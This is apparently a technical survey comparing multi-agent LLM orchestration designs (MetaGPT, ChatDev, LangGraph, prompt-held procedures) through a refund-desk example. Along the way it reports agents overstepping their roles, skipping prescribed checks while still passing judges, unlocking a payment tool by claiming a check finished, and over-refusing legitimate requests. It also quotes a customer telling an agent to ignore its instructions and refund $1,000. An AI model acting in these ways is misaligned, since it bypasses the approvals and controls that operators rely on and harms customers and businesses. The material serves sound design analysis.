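The main rival at the time was *ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023), another simulated software company. It divides the work into design, coding and testing, and each of these into smaller tasks. For each task, the program pairs an instructor with an assistant, such as a reviewer with a programmer. The two talk until they agree on a solution, for at most ten rounds. Only the solution goes on to the next phase.

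The contrast is narrower than "procedure against chat", because both systems fix the order of the phases in code and limit what passes from one phase to the next. They differ in how agents reach a result within a phase.

Conversation has the clear advantage of letting an agent ask about something it does not understand. ChatDev encourages the assistant to request missing details, such as the exact name of a software library, before it answers. Qian and colleagues call this a deliberate "role reversal", because the assistant briefly directs the instructor. Without it, ChatDev's overall quality score fell from 0.40 to 0.31. MetaGPT's design document has a heading for unclear points, but the procedure includes no conversation to settle them.

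Agents also have more chances to swap roles by accident when they converse. ChatDev relies on its prompts to prevent this, but Yang and colleagues still observed its agents overstepping their roles.

Hong and colleagues compared the two systems on seven tasks chosen at random from SoftwareDev, their own collection of 70 programming tasks. The seven included the games Snake and Flappy Bird and a program for managing customer records. People rated each result from 1 (does not work) to 4 (flawless) and counted the corrections it needed, each typically up to three lines long.

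| Measure | ChatDev | MetaGPT without the test loop | MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executability (1 to 4) | 2.25 | 3.67 | 3.75 |
| Human revisions | 2.5 | 2.25 | 0.83 |
| Tokens used | 19,292 | 24,613 | 31,255 |
| Lines of code | 77.5 | 194.6 | 251.4 |
| Running time (seconds) | 762 | 503 | 541 |

Even without the test loop, MetaGPT's programs worked much better than ChatDev's, which is the best evidence in the paper for the procedure and its documents. The fall in human revisions came almost entirely from the loop. The full system used 62% more tokens than ChatDev, but it also wrote over three times as much code. Hong and colleagues count its lower number of tokens per line as an advantage, but that measure favours longer programs, which aren't necessarily better.

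These figures are rough because they come from seven tasks. A task-by-task list in the appendix gives averages of 3.9 and 2.1 instead of 3.75 and 2.25. On all 70 tasks, MetaGPT without the loop averaged 3.36, but there is no corresponding figure for ChatDev.

Hong and colleagues tested the value of the roles by removing some of them on two tasks. The Engineer alone scored 1.0 for executability, needed ten revisions and cost $0.92. Adding the Product Manager raised the score to 2.0, and adding the Architect raised it to 2.5. With the Project Manager as well, the team scored 4.0, needed 2.5 revisions and cost $1.39. But each role also added a document and more work by the model before coding started. The experiment did not include a single agent that wrote the same documents in the same order, which might have done as well.

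Results on short programming exercises suggest that the procedure matters less when there is little to coordinate. On HumanEval, a set of 164 such exercises, MetaGPT with GPT-4 solved 85.9% at the first attempt. The paper's baseline for GPT-4 alone is 67%, but its appendix shows that GPT-4 averaged 81.2% when a program extracted the code from its replies. The test loop contributed 4.2 points of MetaGPT's score, so without it the five roles and their documents did about as well as a single call to GPT-4 with the code extracted this way.

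Qian and colleagues ran their own comparison, in which ChatDev did better than MetaGPT. On their tasks, 88% of ChatDev's programs ran, compared with 41% of MetaGPT's, and ChatDev used fewer tokens (22,949 against 29,279). Human judges preferred ChatDev's program in 88% of pairs. The choice of model may explain part of the reversal, because Qian and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for both systems. In a separate test by Hong and colleagues, MetaGPT's executability score was 3.8 with GPT-4 and 2.8 with GPT-3.5. Each team also chose the tasks and measures on which its own system did best, so neither result shows whether documents work better than conversation.

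Neither team measured role drift, so the claim that written handovers keep agents in role is an inference from the design. Better software is only indirect support for it, because an agent could do part of a colleague's job and still improve the program. The part of a role that stays in the prompt can also matter a great deal, even when code fixes the order of work. When Qian and colleagues removed the roles from ChatDev's prompts, the share of programs that ran fell from 88% to 58%, and the programmer agent wrote only command-line programs because it no longer had an instruction to prefer a graphical interface.

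### Do agents follow the documents they receive?

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *E2EDev*, independently tested MetaGPT and ChatDev on 46 small web applications. One was an on-screen piano whose keys had to play the right sounds and light up for 150 milliseconds. Automatic tests imitated a user's clicks and checked the results. Across six models, MetaGPT met between 0% and 5.4% of the requirements and ChatDev between 11% and 45%. The same models met between 22% and 49% when given a single prompt, without a team of agents. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, likewise note that teams of agents often gain little over single agents on popular benchmarks.

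MetaGPT's scores are so low that they probably reflect faults in the software as well as in the idea. Liu and colleagues got a pass rate of about 50% from it on HumanEval with GPT-4o, compared with the 85.9% originally reported with an older model. They suspect that the Engineer's prompt contributed, because its instructions about tools were more than ten times as long as those about coding. A missing file or a syntax error can also make an application fail nearly every test.

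When experts examined the failures by hand, though, they found problems with the handovers themselves. Inconsistent code, such as missing files, accounted for 44% of MetaGPT's failures. In over 43% of those cases, the Engineer had ignored the file structure that the Architect prescribed. The Engineer had received the design as the procedure required, but still made a decision that belonged to the Architect. This is close to role drift, although Liu and colleagues do not classify it that way.

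A simple admission check could catch this fault. The Architect's file list is already machine-readable, so code could compare it with the files the Engineer produced and send back any mismatch. The original design leaves this comparison to the Engineer, which consults the earlier documents when its code fails. Perhaps the strongest argument for documents in a set format is that they allow code to check one agent's work against another agent's decisions without calling a model, though the designer still has to write the check.

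The Product Manager was told to restate the user's requirements, but it repeatedly rewrote or shortened them, and details were lost before the Architect saw them. A simple fix is to have a program, rather than a model, copy the user's words into the requirements document. Requirements also got lost in ChatDev, where the programmer received general guidance but not the detailed analysis of the requirements, and often left some of them out.

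The Product Manager may have helped in one study and done harm in the other because the requests differed. Many of the SoftwareDev requests were a single line, such as an instruction to create a snake game, so someone had to fill in the details. The *E2EDev* requests already contained about five precise requirements each, with an average length of 64 words, so rewriting them could lose a lot of detail while adding little.

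Better models have not removed the difficulty. Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues (2026) found in *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* that, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, MetaGPT's original pipeline averaged 33.9% accuracy on three kinds of task, while a team that could revise its own plan averaged 79.7%.

### What became of MetaGPT

MetaGPT's developers launched a commercial product based on it, MGX, in February 2025, according to the news list on PyPI's *MetaGPT* page. The company now calls the product Atoms and markets it as an AI team for building a business. The open-source project has slowed down. Beam's *Is FoundationAgents/MetaGPT still actively maintained?* (2026), a page from a service that tracks software projects, showed in May that the code had last changed in January, although the project had about 68,000 GitHub stars.

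The developers have also moved away from entirely fixed roles. In a reply on Product Hunt, they described roles that combine predefined skills with actions that adapt to the project. One of their later papers, AFlow, is about generating workflows automatically instead of by hand. Hong and colleagues had already observed in their original appendix that real software teams often change their procedures as they work.

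## The case for a graph in which code draws the paths and a model may choose among them

MetaGPT suits work whose order the designer knows in advance. In other work, the right next step depends on the result of the last one, and choosing it may take judgement. LangGraph, an open-source library from the company LangChain, can handle both kinds of work. The designer writes an orchestration graph, a program whose nodes are model or tool calls and whose edges are the permitted next steps. Where several edges leave a node, the designer decides whether code or a model chooses the next node, which is called routing.

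### State, nodes and edges

LangChain's guide to building graphs, *Graph API*, begins with the state, a record that all the nodes share. The state has named fields, each with a declared type. A refund desk might have fields for the order record, the verdict and the list of messages. A node is a function that reads the state, does some work and returns new values for some of the fields.

Each field has a reducer, a rule for combining a new value with the old one. By default, the new value replaces the old one, but a list of messages usually needs a reducer that appends. If the Verifier's node returns the verdict "approve" and one message, the verdict overwrites any earlier verdict and the message is appended to the list.

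A normal edge always leads to the same node. A conditional edge calls a routing function, which reads the state and returns the name of the next node. Edges may lead back to earlier nodes, so a graph can contain cycles. Nodes due at the same time run in parallel, in a round called a super-step. A run that exceeds the maximum number of super-steps stops with an error. The default maximum is 10,007, so a designer who wants to catch a stuck agent has to set a much lower one.

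All this is close to StateFlow. The main practical difference is that StateFlow's transition function works from a list of messages, whereas a LangGraph routing function can read a single field. If the Verifier has to fill in a form with a verdict field, the code doesn't need to search the Verifier's reply for the word "approve".

Strands Agents, a comparable framework, also lets designers attach conditions in code to the edges of a graph, but the condition in one example from its *Graph Multi-Agent Pattern* still searches prose. Work moves from research to analysis if the research result contains "successful", so a result containing "unsuccessful" would pass too.

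### The refund desk as a graph

In pseudocode, the refund desk needs four nodes:

```
state
  record, verdict, amount     new values replace old ones
  messages                    new values join the end of the list

nodes
  find     the Retriever looks for the order and fills in record
  check    the Verifier reads record and fills in verdict and amount
  pay      the Executor pays the amount
  staff    a human employee takes over

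edges
  START -> find
  find  -> check if there is a record, otherwise staff
  check -> choose(state), which must be one of: pay, check, END
  pay   -> END if the payment succeeded, otherwise staff
  staff -> END
```

The function `choose` can be ordinary code:

```
choose(state):
  if state.verdict is "approve": return pay
  if state.verdict is "refuse":  return END
  return check
```

It can also put the question to a model:

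```
choose(state):
  return ask_model("What should happen next: pay, check or END?",
                   state.messages)
```

Both versions have the same nodes and edges, and some guarantees depend only on these. The table below compares both with a third version, in which a model may choose any node after each step.

| Guarantee | Code chooses among the drawn paths | A model chooses among the drawn paths | A model may name any node |
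|---|---|---|---|
| The Executor never runs before the Verifier | Yes | Yes | No |
| The run enters `pay` at most once | Yes | Yes | No |
| The Executor runs only after an approval | Yes | No | No |
| The run stops at the step limit | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Suppose the Verifier refuses a refund because the customer reported the broken kettle too late, but adds that the shop would normally approve such a claim. The code reads "refuse" in the verdict field and ends the run. A model that reads the messages may give too much weight to the added remark and choose `pay`. The graph allows this because it has an edge from `check` to `pay`.

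Letting a model choose the path makes more sense where code can't sort the possibilities and a mistake does little harm. A customer's first message might be about a refund, a lost parcel or a rude courier, in any wording. A model could choose which part of the graph should handle it, and a wrong choice would waste a few steps. The same graph can use code for the one choice that leads to a payment.

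### Paths that nobody drew

In the pseudocode, `choose` must return one of three destinations. LangGraph enforces such a list only if the designer supplies it in the right form. LangChain's *add_conditional_edges* describes an optional map from the routing function's return values to nodes. If the map is present, a value missing from it stops the run. In *KeyError*, LangChain forum user bharatipatil2308 reported this problem with version 0.6. The program crashed when the routing function tried to end the run, because the map was empty, even though a separate edge led from the same node to the end.

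For a refund desk, a crash is better than an unauthorised payment, but the designer still has to decide what happens to the customer. One option is to route any unlisted answer to `staff`. Without a map, the routing function can return the name of any node, so a model's unexpected answer may become a real transition.

A node can also bypass the edges. LangChain's *Command* (2024) introduced "edgeless graphs", in which a node returns its changes to the state along with the name of any node in the graph to run next. LangChain added this because fixed edges made it awkward for agents to hand work to one another. Designers can still list the destinations they intend, but LangChain's *add_node* warns that this list affects only how the graph is drawn. A diagram may therefore show two arrows leaving `check` even though the program can go from there to any node.

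A Command also adds to a node's normal edges instead of replacing them. Suppose a designer gives `check` a Command that sends doubtful cases to `staff`, but forgets to delete an old edge from `check` to `pay`. `staff` and `pay` will both run, and the customer will get her refund while an employee is still considering it. For this reason, LangChain advises against using a Command and normal edges on the same node.

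An undrawn path is therefore impossible only if every conditional edge has a map and no node uses a Command to pass on a model's free choice. A designer who wants the guarantees in the table has to check the code as well as the diagram.

### Why designers choose graphs

In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of agent designs, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026) describe a shift in industry from open-ended conversation between agents to explicit graphs. This approach is often called "flow engineering", because the developer designs the flow of control and the model makes local decisions within it. Arunkumar and colleagues argue that it makes long runs easier to debug and lets developers insert approvals and checks at exact points. They also expect it to make runaway loops rarer and less severe, although they base this on the design rather than on measurements.

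The graph also leaves each agent a lot of freedom. The Retriever may try the order number first, then the customer's email address, then a misspelling of her surname. The designer doesn't need to foresee any of this, because the edges depend only on whether `find` ends with a record. A strict state machine with a separate state for each kind of search would need more transitions and would break more often when customers did something new.

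Graphs also help with recovery after a failure. LangChain's *Persistence* describes LangGraph's checkpointer, which saves a snapshot of the state after each super-step. If the payment service is down when the Executor's node runs, the desk can restart from the last successful step, so the Retriever and the Verifier don't have to repeat their work.

Developers can also replay an old run, or branch off from any saved point to try an alternative. This could help them study role drift. If the Verifier starts giving orders in its third turn, a developer can go back to the snapshot before that turn, change the role prompt and see whether the Verifier does it again.

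Approval steps use the same snapshots. When a node calls `interrupt`, LangGraph saves the state and waits indefinitely for a person to answer. LangChain also suggests putting an interrupt inside a tool, so that the tool pauses for approval whenever an agent calls it. This protects against role drift more reliably than an approval node in front of `pay`. If the Verifier gets access to the payment tool, it will bypass the approval node, but the tool will still pause for a person's approval.

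Recovery and approval can both repeat an action, though, because LangGraph resumes an interrupted node by running it again from the beginning. If the Executor's node pays £40 and then pauses to ask an employee to confirm the receipt, the employee's answer will trigger a second £40 payment. The same can happen if the node fails just after paying. A run can therefore pay twice even though the table guarantees that it enters `pay` at most once. LangChain recommends putting such actions after the pause and making them safe to repeat. For example, the desk could send the order number with each payment so that the bank can reject duplicates.

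Approved facts can also go out of date during a long pause. If the Verifier checks a refund on Friday and an employee approves it on Monday, a colleague may have refunded the customer by phone in between. LangChain advises rereading prices, stock or policies before acting.

### Supervisors and handoffs

LangGraph users often want agents to pass work to one another without a predefined path for every case. LangChain describes two common patterns for doing this, and both move some of the routing back to a model.

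In the supervisor pattern, a main agent calls the other agents as tools. It decides which agent to call, what to tell it and how to combine the results. By default, the other agents start each call with a clean context, which should help them stay in role. But the supervisor keeps the whole conversation and has the broadest job. At the refund desk, it could call the Executor without calling the Verifier first, or change a refusal to an approval when it passes on the result.

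In the handoff pattern, an agent calls a tool that changes a field in the state, such as `active_agent` or `current_step`. The program then either switches to another agent or gives the same agent a different prompt and tools. LangChain recommends keeping a single agent in most cases because that is simpler. It suggests the handoff pattern for customer support, where an agent might have to collect a warranty number before it can process a refund.

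Changing the available tools at each step controls both the order of steps and the agent's access to tools, because the payment tool can be withheld while `current_step` is "check". But a model also calls the tool that changes the step. Unless that tool's code verifies that there is an approval, the agent can unlock the payment tool by reporting that the check is finished.

The two patterns also differ in how many model calls and tokens they use. In a worked example from LangChain's *Multi-agent*, a user asks a system to buy coffee and then asks again. The supervisor needs four model calls each time. With handoffs, the first request takes three calls and the second takes two, because the coffee agent is still active. When the user asks for a comparison of three programming languages, the supervisor needs five calls and about 9,000 tokens, whereas handoffs need at least seven calls and 14,000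 tokens. The supervisor uses fewer because it can run three specialists in parallel. Handoffs save calls on repeated requests by keeping an agent in the conversation, which is also when earlier studies observed drift.

LangChain no longer actively maintains its supervisor package and tells users to build the supervisor pattern from agents and tools instead. It also notes that a single agent with suitable tools can often do as well as several. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* advises developers to start with one agent and add specialists only for a clear gain, such as keeping capabilities apart. Keeping approval separate from payment is one such gain.

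### How predictable is the order?

Wei (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs*, compares agent systems as schedulers, programs that decide which piece of work to run next. A scheduler has a ready set *U*, which contains the nodes whose predecessors have all finished, and a policy *P* that selects from *U*. The same state always leads to the same choice if *P* is a function, but may lead to different choices if *P* is only a relation.

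In an ordinary agent loop, the model produces one action at a time, so *U* has at most one member and nobody can inspect the policy. In LangGraph, *U* may contain several nodes. Wei calls LangGraph's policy semi-deterministic because the edges limit what can run next, while a model's output determines which conditional edge the program follows.

In the version of the refund desk where code reads the verdict, the same state always leads to the same next node, so the policy is deterministic by Wei's definition, even though a model wrote the verdict. In the version where a model reads the messages, the same state may lead to `pay` on one run and END on another. Whether a LangGraph program is predictable therefore depends largely on how its designer writes the routing functions.

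Wei proposes a stricter design called Graph Harness. A planner, which may be a model, first writes the whole plan as a graph without cycles. Code checks the plan for faults such as unreachable nodes, and after that nobody can change it. The program runs every node whose predecessors have finished, and no model does any routing. Each node has a contract for its output, and the program counts the node as finished only if the output meets that contract.

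If a node fails, the program must first retry it, then try changing its settings, and only then request a new plan. A counter on each node prevents the system from skipping a step. The history of failures stays out of the working agents' context because it could influence their later work. Wei proves that a plan with finite limits on time and retries always ends. The proof is for a fixed plan, so a system that keeps requesting new plans would need a limit on those as well.

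Graph Harness would enforce the order of the refund desk's steps more strictly, but it would handle refusals badly. A node normally becomes ready when its predecessors have succeeded, whatever they concluded. If the Verifier correctly refuses a refund, `check` has succeeded and `pay` is ready to run. The designer could make the contract accept only approvals, but then every refusal would count as a failure, and the program would make the Verifier try again. It would be better for `pay` to read the verdict first, which amounts to hiding a conditional edge inside the node.

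Wei designed Graph Harness for engineering tasks whose steps are clear in advance, and says LangGraph is the better choice when the structure emerges during the work. Nobody has built Graph Harness yet, so there are no results to compare. Wei outlines an experiment that would add a planner, an enforced order, a graph and the levels of recovery one at a time, which could show how much each contributes.

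The evidence behind the design is also thin. Wei examined 70 open-source agent projects and saw repeated failure loops in three of the four built on graphs, but in none of the seven built on state machines. Both groups are tiny, and Wei acknowledges that another reviewer might classify the projects differently. Agent loops made up 60% of the sample and graphs only about 5%, so most of these projects had not made the shift that Arunkumar and colleagues describe.

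Wei also says LangGraph's nodes and edges can change during a run. LangChain describes a more limited kind of change, in which designers must compile a graph before running it, but a paused run resumes on whichever version they have compiled by then. If someone edits and recompiles the refund graph over the weekend, a case that paused for approval on Friday and resumes on Monday will follow the edited edges. A company that has to explain its payments later should record the graph version with each run.

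### What a node can still write

Arunkumar and colleagues write that the graph's boundary defines which actions are possible. This is true of moves between nodes, but the graph, like a state machine, does not restrict what an agent does with its tools during its turn.

Any node can also write to any field of the shared state, including fields outside the input it declares. If the Retriever's function copies everything its model returns into the state, a Retriever that has drifted can fill in the verdict. The desk's edges still send the work to `check`, but the Verifier now sees "approve" already entered as the verdict. Declared types don't prevent this, because "approve" is a valid verdict whichever node writes it. The designer can prevent it by having the Retriever's function return only the order record.

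Messages are harder to control. As in StateFlow, any instruction that the Verifier adds to its approval reaches the Executor if the Executor's node reads the full list of messages.

To stop this, the designer has to add an admission check as a separate node between `check` and `pay`. It could compare the amount with the price in the order record, and pass on only the order number and the amount, without the Verifier's prose. Ordinary code can do both reliably. Checks that rely on a model's judgement are less reliable, and Wei gives a bound for a series of them. If the errors are independent and an output that passes the check on node *v* is correct with probability *p*ᵥ, then every output is correct with probability at least the product of the *p*ᵥ. For three checks that are each 95% reliable, the bound is about 86%.

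## The case for leaving the procedure in the prompt

Wu and colleagues built StateFlow because they doubted that a model could judge its own progress through a procedure, but the models they tested date from 2023. Dennis, Diamond and colleagues argue in *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks* (2026) that a capable recent model keeps track of its place well if its prompt contains the whole procedure. They also argue that using an orchestrator, a program that chooses each step and gives the model the instructions for it, now makes the results worse.

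### Why an orchestrator might do harm

An orchestrator often shows the model only the instructions for the current step. Dennis and colleagues think this splits up the model's reasoning, so that each reply suits the step but not necessarily the whole conversation. Suppose the customer with the broken kettle mentions in her first message that her bank card has expired. A model that has read the whole refund procedure can see that the desk will have to pay her later and can ask for new bank details straight away, whereas a model that has read only the instructions for finding an order has no reason to ask.

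Every branch can also introduce a mistake. The orchestrator may misidentify the state of the conversation, two conditions may hold at once, or the instructions for the chosen step may not fit what the customer just wrote. In a long procedure, an early mistake carries through to later steps. If an insurance system files a claim under the wrong type, it will ask the wrong questions and then apply the wrong coverage rules.

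Prompts are also easier to change. According to Strands Agents' *Introducing Strands Agent SOPs*, a new behaviour that may take a sentence to add to a prompt can take hundreds of lines in a workflow defined in code.

### The comparison with LangGraph

Dennis and colleagues wrote three customer-service procedures as flowcharts. The flowcharts for travel booking and Zoom technical support each had 14 nodes and three decision points. The one for insurance claims had 55 nodes and six decision points.

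In the prompt version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the entire flowchart as numbered text, with instructions such as "go to step 4 if information is missing." It had to work out its current step from the conversation. In the LangGraph version, the same model received a general description of its job and the instructions for the current node. At each decision point, an extra model call chose the next edge.

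Another copy of Claude Sonnet played the customer. It was given a list of wishes and a personality, but not the flowchart. Each version handled 200 scenarios per procedure, for a total of 1,200 conversations. Claude Sonnet then scored every conversation from 1 to 5 on five criteria, without being told which version had produced it. One criterion, task success, was whether the agent had followed the procedure to an end point. Dennis and colleagues counted a task success score of 3 or lower as a failure.

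| Procedure | Version | Failures | Model calls per conversation | Tokens per conversation | Cost per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | Prompt | 11.5% | 8.7 | 27,687 | $0.103 |
| Travel | LangGraph | 24% | 10.8 | 17,645 | $0.077 |
| Zoom | Prompt | 0.5% | 6.9 | 21,429 | $0.076 |
| Zoom | LangGraph | 9% | 9.4 | 12,517 | $0.054 |
| Insurance | Prompt | 5% | 10.0 | 68,132 | $0.223 |
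| Insurance | LangGraph | 17% | 17.3 | 42,876 | $0.174 |

The prompt version also scored higher on all five criteria in all three procedures. Its largest lead was in consistency on travel booking, where it scored 4.96 against 4.32. It made fewer model calls but cost 30% to 40% more, because the program sent the flowchart with every call.

The prompt version failed less often on the 55-node insurance procedure than on the 14-node travel procedure, so a longer flowchart did not in itself cause more failures. This is some evidence against the common worry that agents ignore instructions in long prompts. Strands Agents, for instance, warns in its documentation that this starts to happen when a single prompt covers 30 or more steps. But the whole insurance flowchart was only about 4,000 tokens, and a real company's procedures may be far longer.

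A Claude judge may score text that Claude wrote freely higher than text that Claude wrote under a template, so Dennis and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rescore all the conversations. Eleven of the fifteen comparisons significantly favoured the prompt and none favoured LangGraph. The prompt kept its lead in task success, accuracy and consistency for every procedure, though the gaps in task success shrank to between 0.17 and 0.27 points. Its lead in naturalness almost vanished, which suggests that the first judge did have this bias. The failure rates in the table come from the first judge's scores.

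### What the comparison leaves open

The result is good evidence against graphs in which a model chooses the path, but it doesn't show how a graph would do if code made the choices. Code could have made some of the choices here. For example, the first decision point in travel booking depends mainly on whether the customer has given a destination, dates, the number of travellers and a budget. If the model recorded these in a form with four fields, one line of code could check whether any was empty.

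The design also had the model judge the same question twice. At a decision point, the node's instructions told the model to work out which case applied and reply accordingly, and a separate call then chose the edge. Suppose the model decides in the first call that the customer has given enough information, and presents three holidays, but decides in the second that something is missing. At the next node, the agent will ask the customer for details she has already given. Dennis and colleagues saw the travel agent loop between assessment and information gathering, and such disagreements may be one cause. With LangGraph's Command, a single call could have both written the reply and named the next node.

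The two versions also differed in how much of the procedure each prompt contained, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of that difference from the effect of using a graph. If the LangGraph version did worse mainly because its prompts showed one node at a time, the fix is to include more of the procedure. A graph can track the current step and still put the whole flowchart in every prompt, with that step marked.

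The published example conversations don't settle the matter either. In one, four friends want to visit Spain, and the LangGraph agent plans for a total budget of €2,600 when the customer meant €2,600 each. Dennis and colleagues blame information lost between nodes, but the simulated customer had just written "with €2600 total for 4 people" and only corrected it afterwards. In the Zoom example, both agents suggested checking the Mac's microphone permission. One simulated customer found that the browser lacked permission, which solved the problem, while the other replied that the browser already had it. Such luck should largely even out over 200 conversations, so the averages still count, but the explanation for them remains uncertain.

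The refund desk differs from these tests in more important ways. In the tests, a single agent served each customer, so there was no other agent whose job it could take over. It had no payment tool and couldn't do anything else irreversible, and the simulated customers weren't trying to get money they weren't owed. Dennis and colleagues say orchestration may still help when the work involves external systems or several models.

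Their judges also read only the conversation. The published scoring prompt includes a question about whether the agent moved through all the stages, but it doesn't include the flowchart, so an agent that skipped a check and closed the conversation smoothly could still get full marks. Success and compliance rates can differ widely. In *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026), a test of whether agents follow regulations under pressure, GPT-5 had a success rate of 98.2% and a compliance rate of 35.2%.

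### Tests in which the agent uses tools

Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, come closest to repeating the comparison with tools. They gave four open-weight models the same instructions for 13 business procedures, such as classifying dangerous goods and checking a company's identity, in two ways. In one version, the system prompt contained the whole procedure. In the other, a server sent one step at a time, moving to the next when the model reported an output for the current one. This version used no extra model calls to choose the path. The 15,475 runs used simulated tools, and a program recorded every tool call.

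The results partly support Dennis and colleagues. Accuracy fell by 2.5 to 4.7 percentage points for the three more capable models when they saw one step at a time. The fourth, a small model, showed no clear change. The losses were largest in procedures with many branches, where a model needs to look ahead. In video classification, the share of answers that were both correct and backed by the prescribed tool calls fell by 21.6 points, averaged over all four models.

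But the tool records also show skipped checks that a judge of conversations would miss. When the company-identity procedure was in the prompt, each model reached 31–49% of its correct answers without running any of the prescribed checks. Releasing the steps one at a time cut this to 0–8%. Across twelve procedures, the share of runs in which the three capable models called at least half of the expected tools rose from 86–95% to 97–99%.

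A bank that has to prove it checked a customer's identity may accept losing a few points of accuracy to do so, but a travel agency probably wouldn't. The gain in adherence is also less certain than it looks, because it depends on what share of the expected tools an agent must use to count as following the procedure. When Schabert and Peters required all of them instead of half, two of the capable models followed the procedure less often with single steps than with the full prompt. They warn that the benchmark doesn't list which tools each task strictly requires, so neither version of the measure is fully reliable.

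The server also didn't choose between branches based on what the tools returned, which Schabert and Peters leave for future work. Their experiment therefore tests a fixed sequence of instructions and doesn't settle whether a state machine with well-designed branches would help.

Strands Agents' *How Steering Hooks Achieved 100% Agent Accuracy Where Prompts and Workflows Failed* reports a smaller test, in which Clare Liguori, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, had a chatbot renew library books. The agent had to check that nobody had recalled the book, use the right library card number, renew for at most 30 days, send a confirmation and stay encouraging. Liguori ran each version of the agent 100 times on each of six scenarios.

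| Version | Runs passed | Average input tokens | Average output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short summary of the rules in the prompt | 82.5% | 2,329 | 430 |
| Detailed procedure in the prompt | 99.8% | 9,879 | 459 |
| Graph of specialised agents | 80.8% | 3,116 | 1,125 |
| Code checks on tool calls, and a model's check on tone | 100% | 3,346 | 598 |

The gap between the first two rows shows how much the quality of a prompt matters. With the short summary, the model often skipped the confirmation or renewed a book without checking its status. With the detailed procedure, it failed in one of 600 runs.

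The graph's score is misleading by itself. Liguori designed the graph for renewals, but in one scenario the customer only asked which books she had borrowed. This was an out-of-workflow query, meaning one the procedure did not foresee at that point, and the graph failed it 98 times out of 100. In the other five scenarios it passed 96.6% of the time, which is still below the detailed prompt, mostly because the graph did worse when a user asked the agent to be rude.

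The last version is the most relevant to the refund desk. It left the order of work to the model, but whenever the model tried to renew a book, ordinary code checked the record of earlier tool calls. If the status check was missing or the card number was wrong, the code cancelled the call and sent the model instructions for fixing it. This is an admission check on an action, and it needs no graph. It beat the detailed prompt by only one run, so the test doesn't establish that it is more reliable, but it used about a third as many input tokens. Liguori was promoting this feature and wrote all the versions herself.

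Code has a clearer advantage when an agent has to refuse some requests. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) used customer-service tasks in which policy sometimes forbids what the customer wants. Rules in the prompt raised the safety score from 32% to 94%, but the agents blocked so many legitimate requests that average success fell to 64%. When code checked formal rules instead, safety reached 98% without a comparable drop in success.

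### Do better models make orchestration unnecessary?

Dennis and colleagues suggest that models may no longer need the frameworks built to help them. They tested only one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so their data cannot show such a trend. If they are right, the case for leaving the procedure in the prompt should be stronger now, because the best models of late 2026 are well ahead of the one they tested.

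Some developers' experience fits this view. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a harness, the program that supplies a model's prompts and tools, as a set of assumptions about what the model can't do alone, and these can go out of date. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as its context filled up, so Anthropic's engineers made the harness reset the context. They cite the need for these resets as an assumption to question after their move to Claude Opus 4.5.

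Research on harnesses also supports this case, though not uniformly. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models wrote harnesses for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini. The weaker model did better with a harness than without one in all 72 runs, but the paper concludes that a stronger model has less room to improve, and that a harness may then disrupt behaviour that was already correct. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) similarly argues that, in machine-learning engineering, a stronger model with a basic harness tends to close the gap that a specialised harness had opened for a weaker one.

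However, *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol still benefited from a procedure supplied by developers, even though the general agent had the information and tools to construct one itself. This supports giving a strong model a procedure, but not necessarily enforcing it in code. In *Compile, Then Page*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) found that showing only the active step helped two strong models and harmed weak ones, the opposite of the expected pattern.

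All this evidence concerns whether a model needs help to do the job well. Access control is meant for agents that leave their roles, and a more capable model makes it unnecessary only if the model also leaves its role so rarely that the company can accept the remaining risk.

### What developers recommend

Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents* distinguishes workflows, in which predefined code paths direct the models, from agents, which control their own process. It recommends workflows for well-defined tasks that need predictable results, and agents where flexibility matters more. *AI Workflows vs Agents* reproduces this advice. By that rule, the three procedures that Dennis and colleagues tested should have suited a workflow, but putting the procedure in the prompt worked better.

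Anthropic has since encouraged developers to leave more decisions to the model. Its *Agent Harness Design* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, when allowed to start subagents, scored 2.8% higher than the best single-agent runs on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. This supports letting a model organise research, but it is much weaker evidence about procedures that require approval.

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* repeats the company's advice to start with one agent. It suggests handling similar cases with one prompt template that has variables for the details of each policy. It says developers should consider splitting the work among several agents when a prompt contains many if-then branches, or when the agent keeps choosing the wrong one among similar tools. The guide also warns that graphs which specify every branch in advance become cumbersome as the work gets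 more complex. OpenAI bases this advice on customer deployments but gives no measurements. It also has a competing product to promote, which lets developers write the flow in ordinary code.

The advice about branches fits poorly with the insurance result, where one prompt handled six decision points better than the graph did. OpenAI wrote the guide when o1 and o3-mini were advanced models, so it may recommend splitting a prompt sooner than current models need.

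The guide is more cautious about actions. It lists refund approval as a good job for an agent because the work takes judgement, but it also tells developers to rate each tool's risk based on whether the action is reversible and how much money is involved. A high rating can trigger an automatic check before the tool runs. The guide's example of an attack is a customer who tells the agent to ignore its instructions and refund $1,000.

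Amazon's developers have gone furthest in writing procedures as prose. Their "agent SOPs", which Strands Agents has released as open source, are text documents that divide a job into steps and mark each instruction with MUST, SHOULD or MAY. These words come from a 1997 internet standard, in which MUST marks an absolute requirement and MAY an option. An SOP can require an agent to confirm that a folder exists before analysing the files, but let it decide how to describe them. Developers can chain SOPs for long jobs, so that an agent following one SOP writes documents for use in the next, much as MetaGPT's agents do.

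Strands Agents reports that Amazon's teams use thousands of these documents, which suggests that people find them convenient but doesn't show that agents follow them. Schabert, who also works at AWS, and Peters provide better evidence. In a preliminary study with DeepSeek V3.2, they rewrote ordinary procedures in this style, and the average success rate rose from 61% to 83%. In earlier trials, the capitalised words alone had almost no effect. The useful changes were naming the exact tool for each step, stating the decision thresholds and spelling out the unusual cases. When a server then released the same text one step at a time, success fell to 78%. In this study, at least, writing the procedure clearly made much more difference than using code to control the order of its steps.

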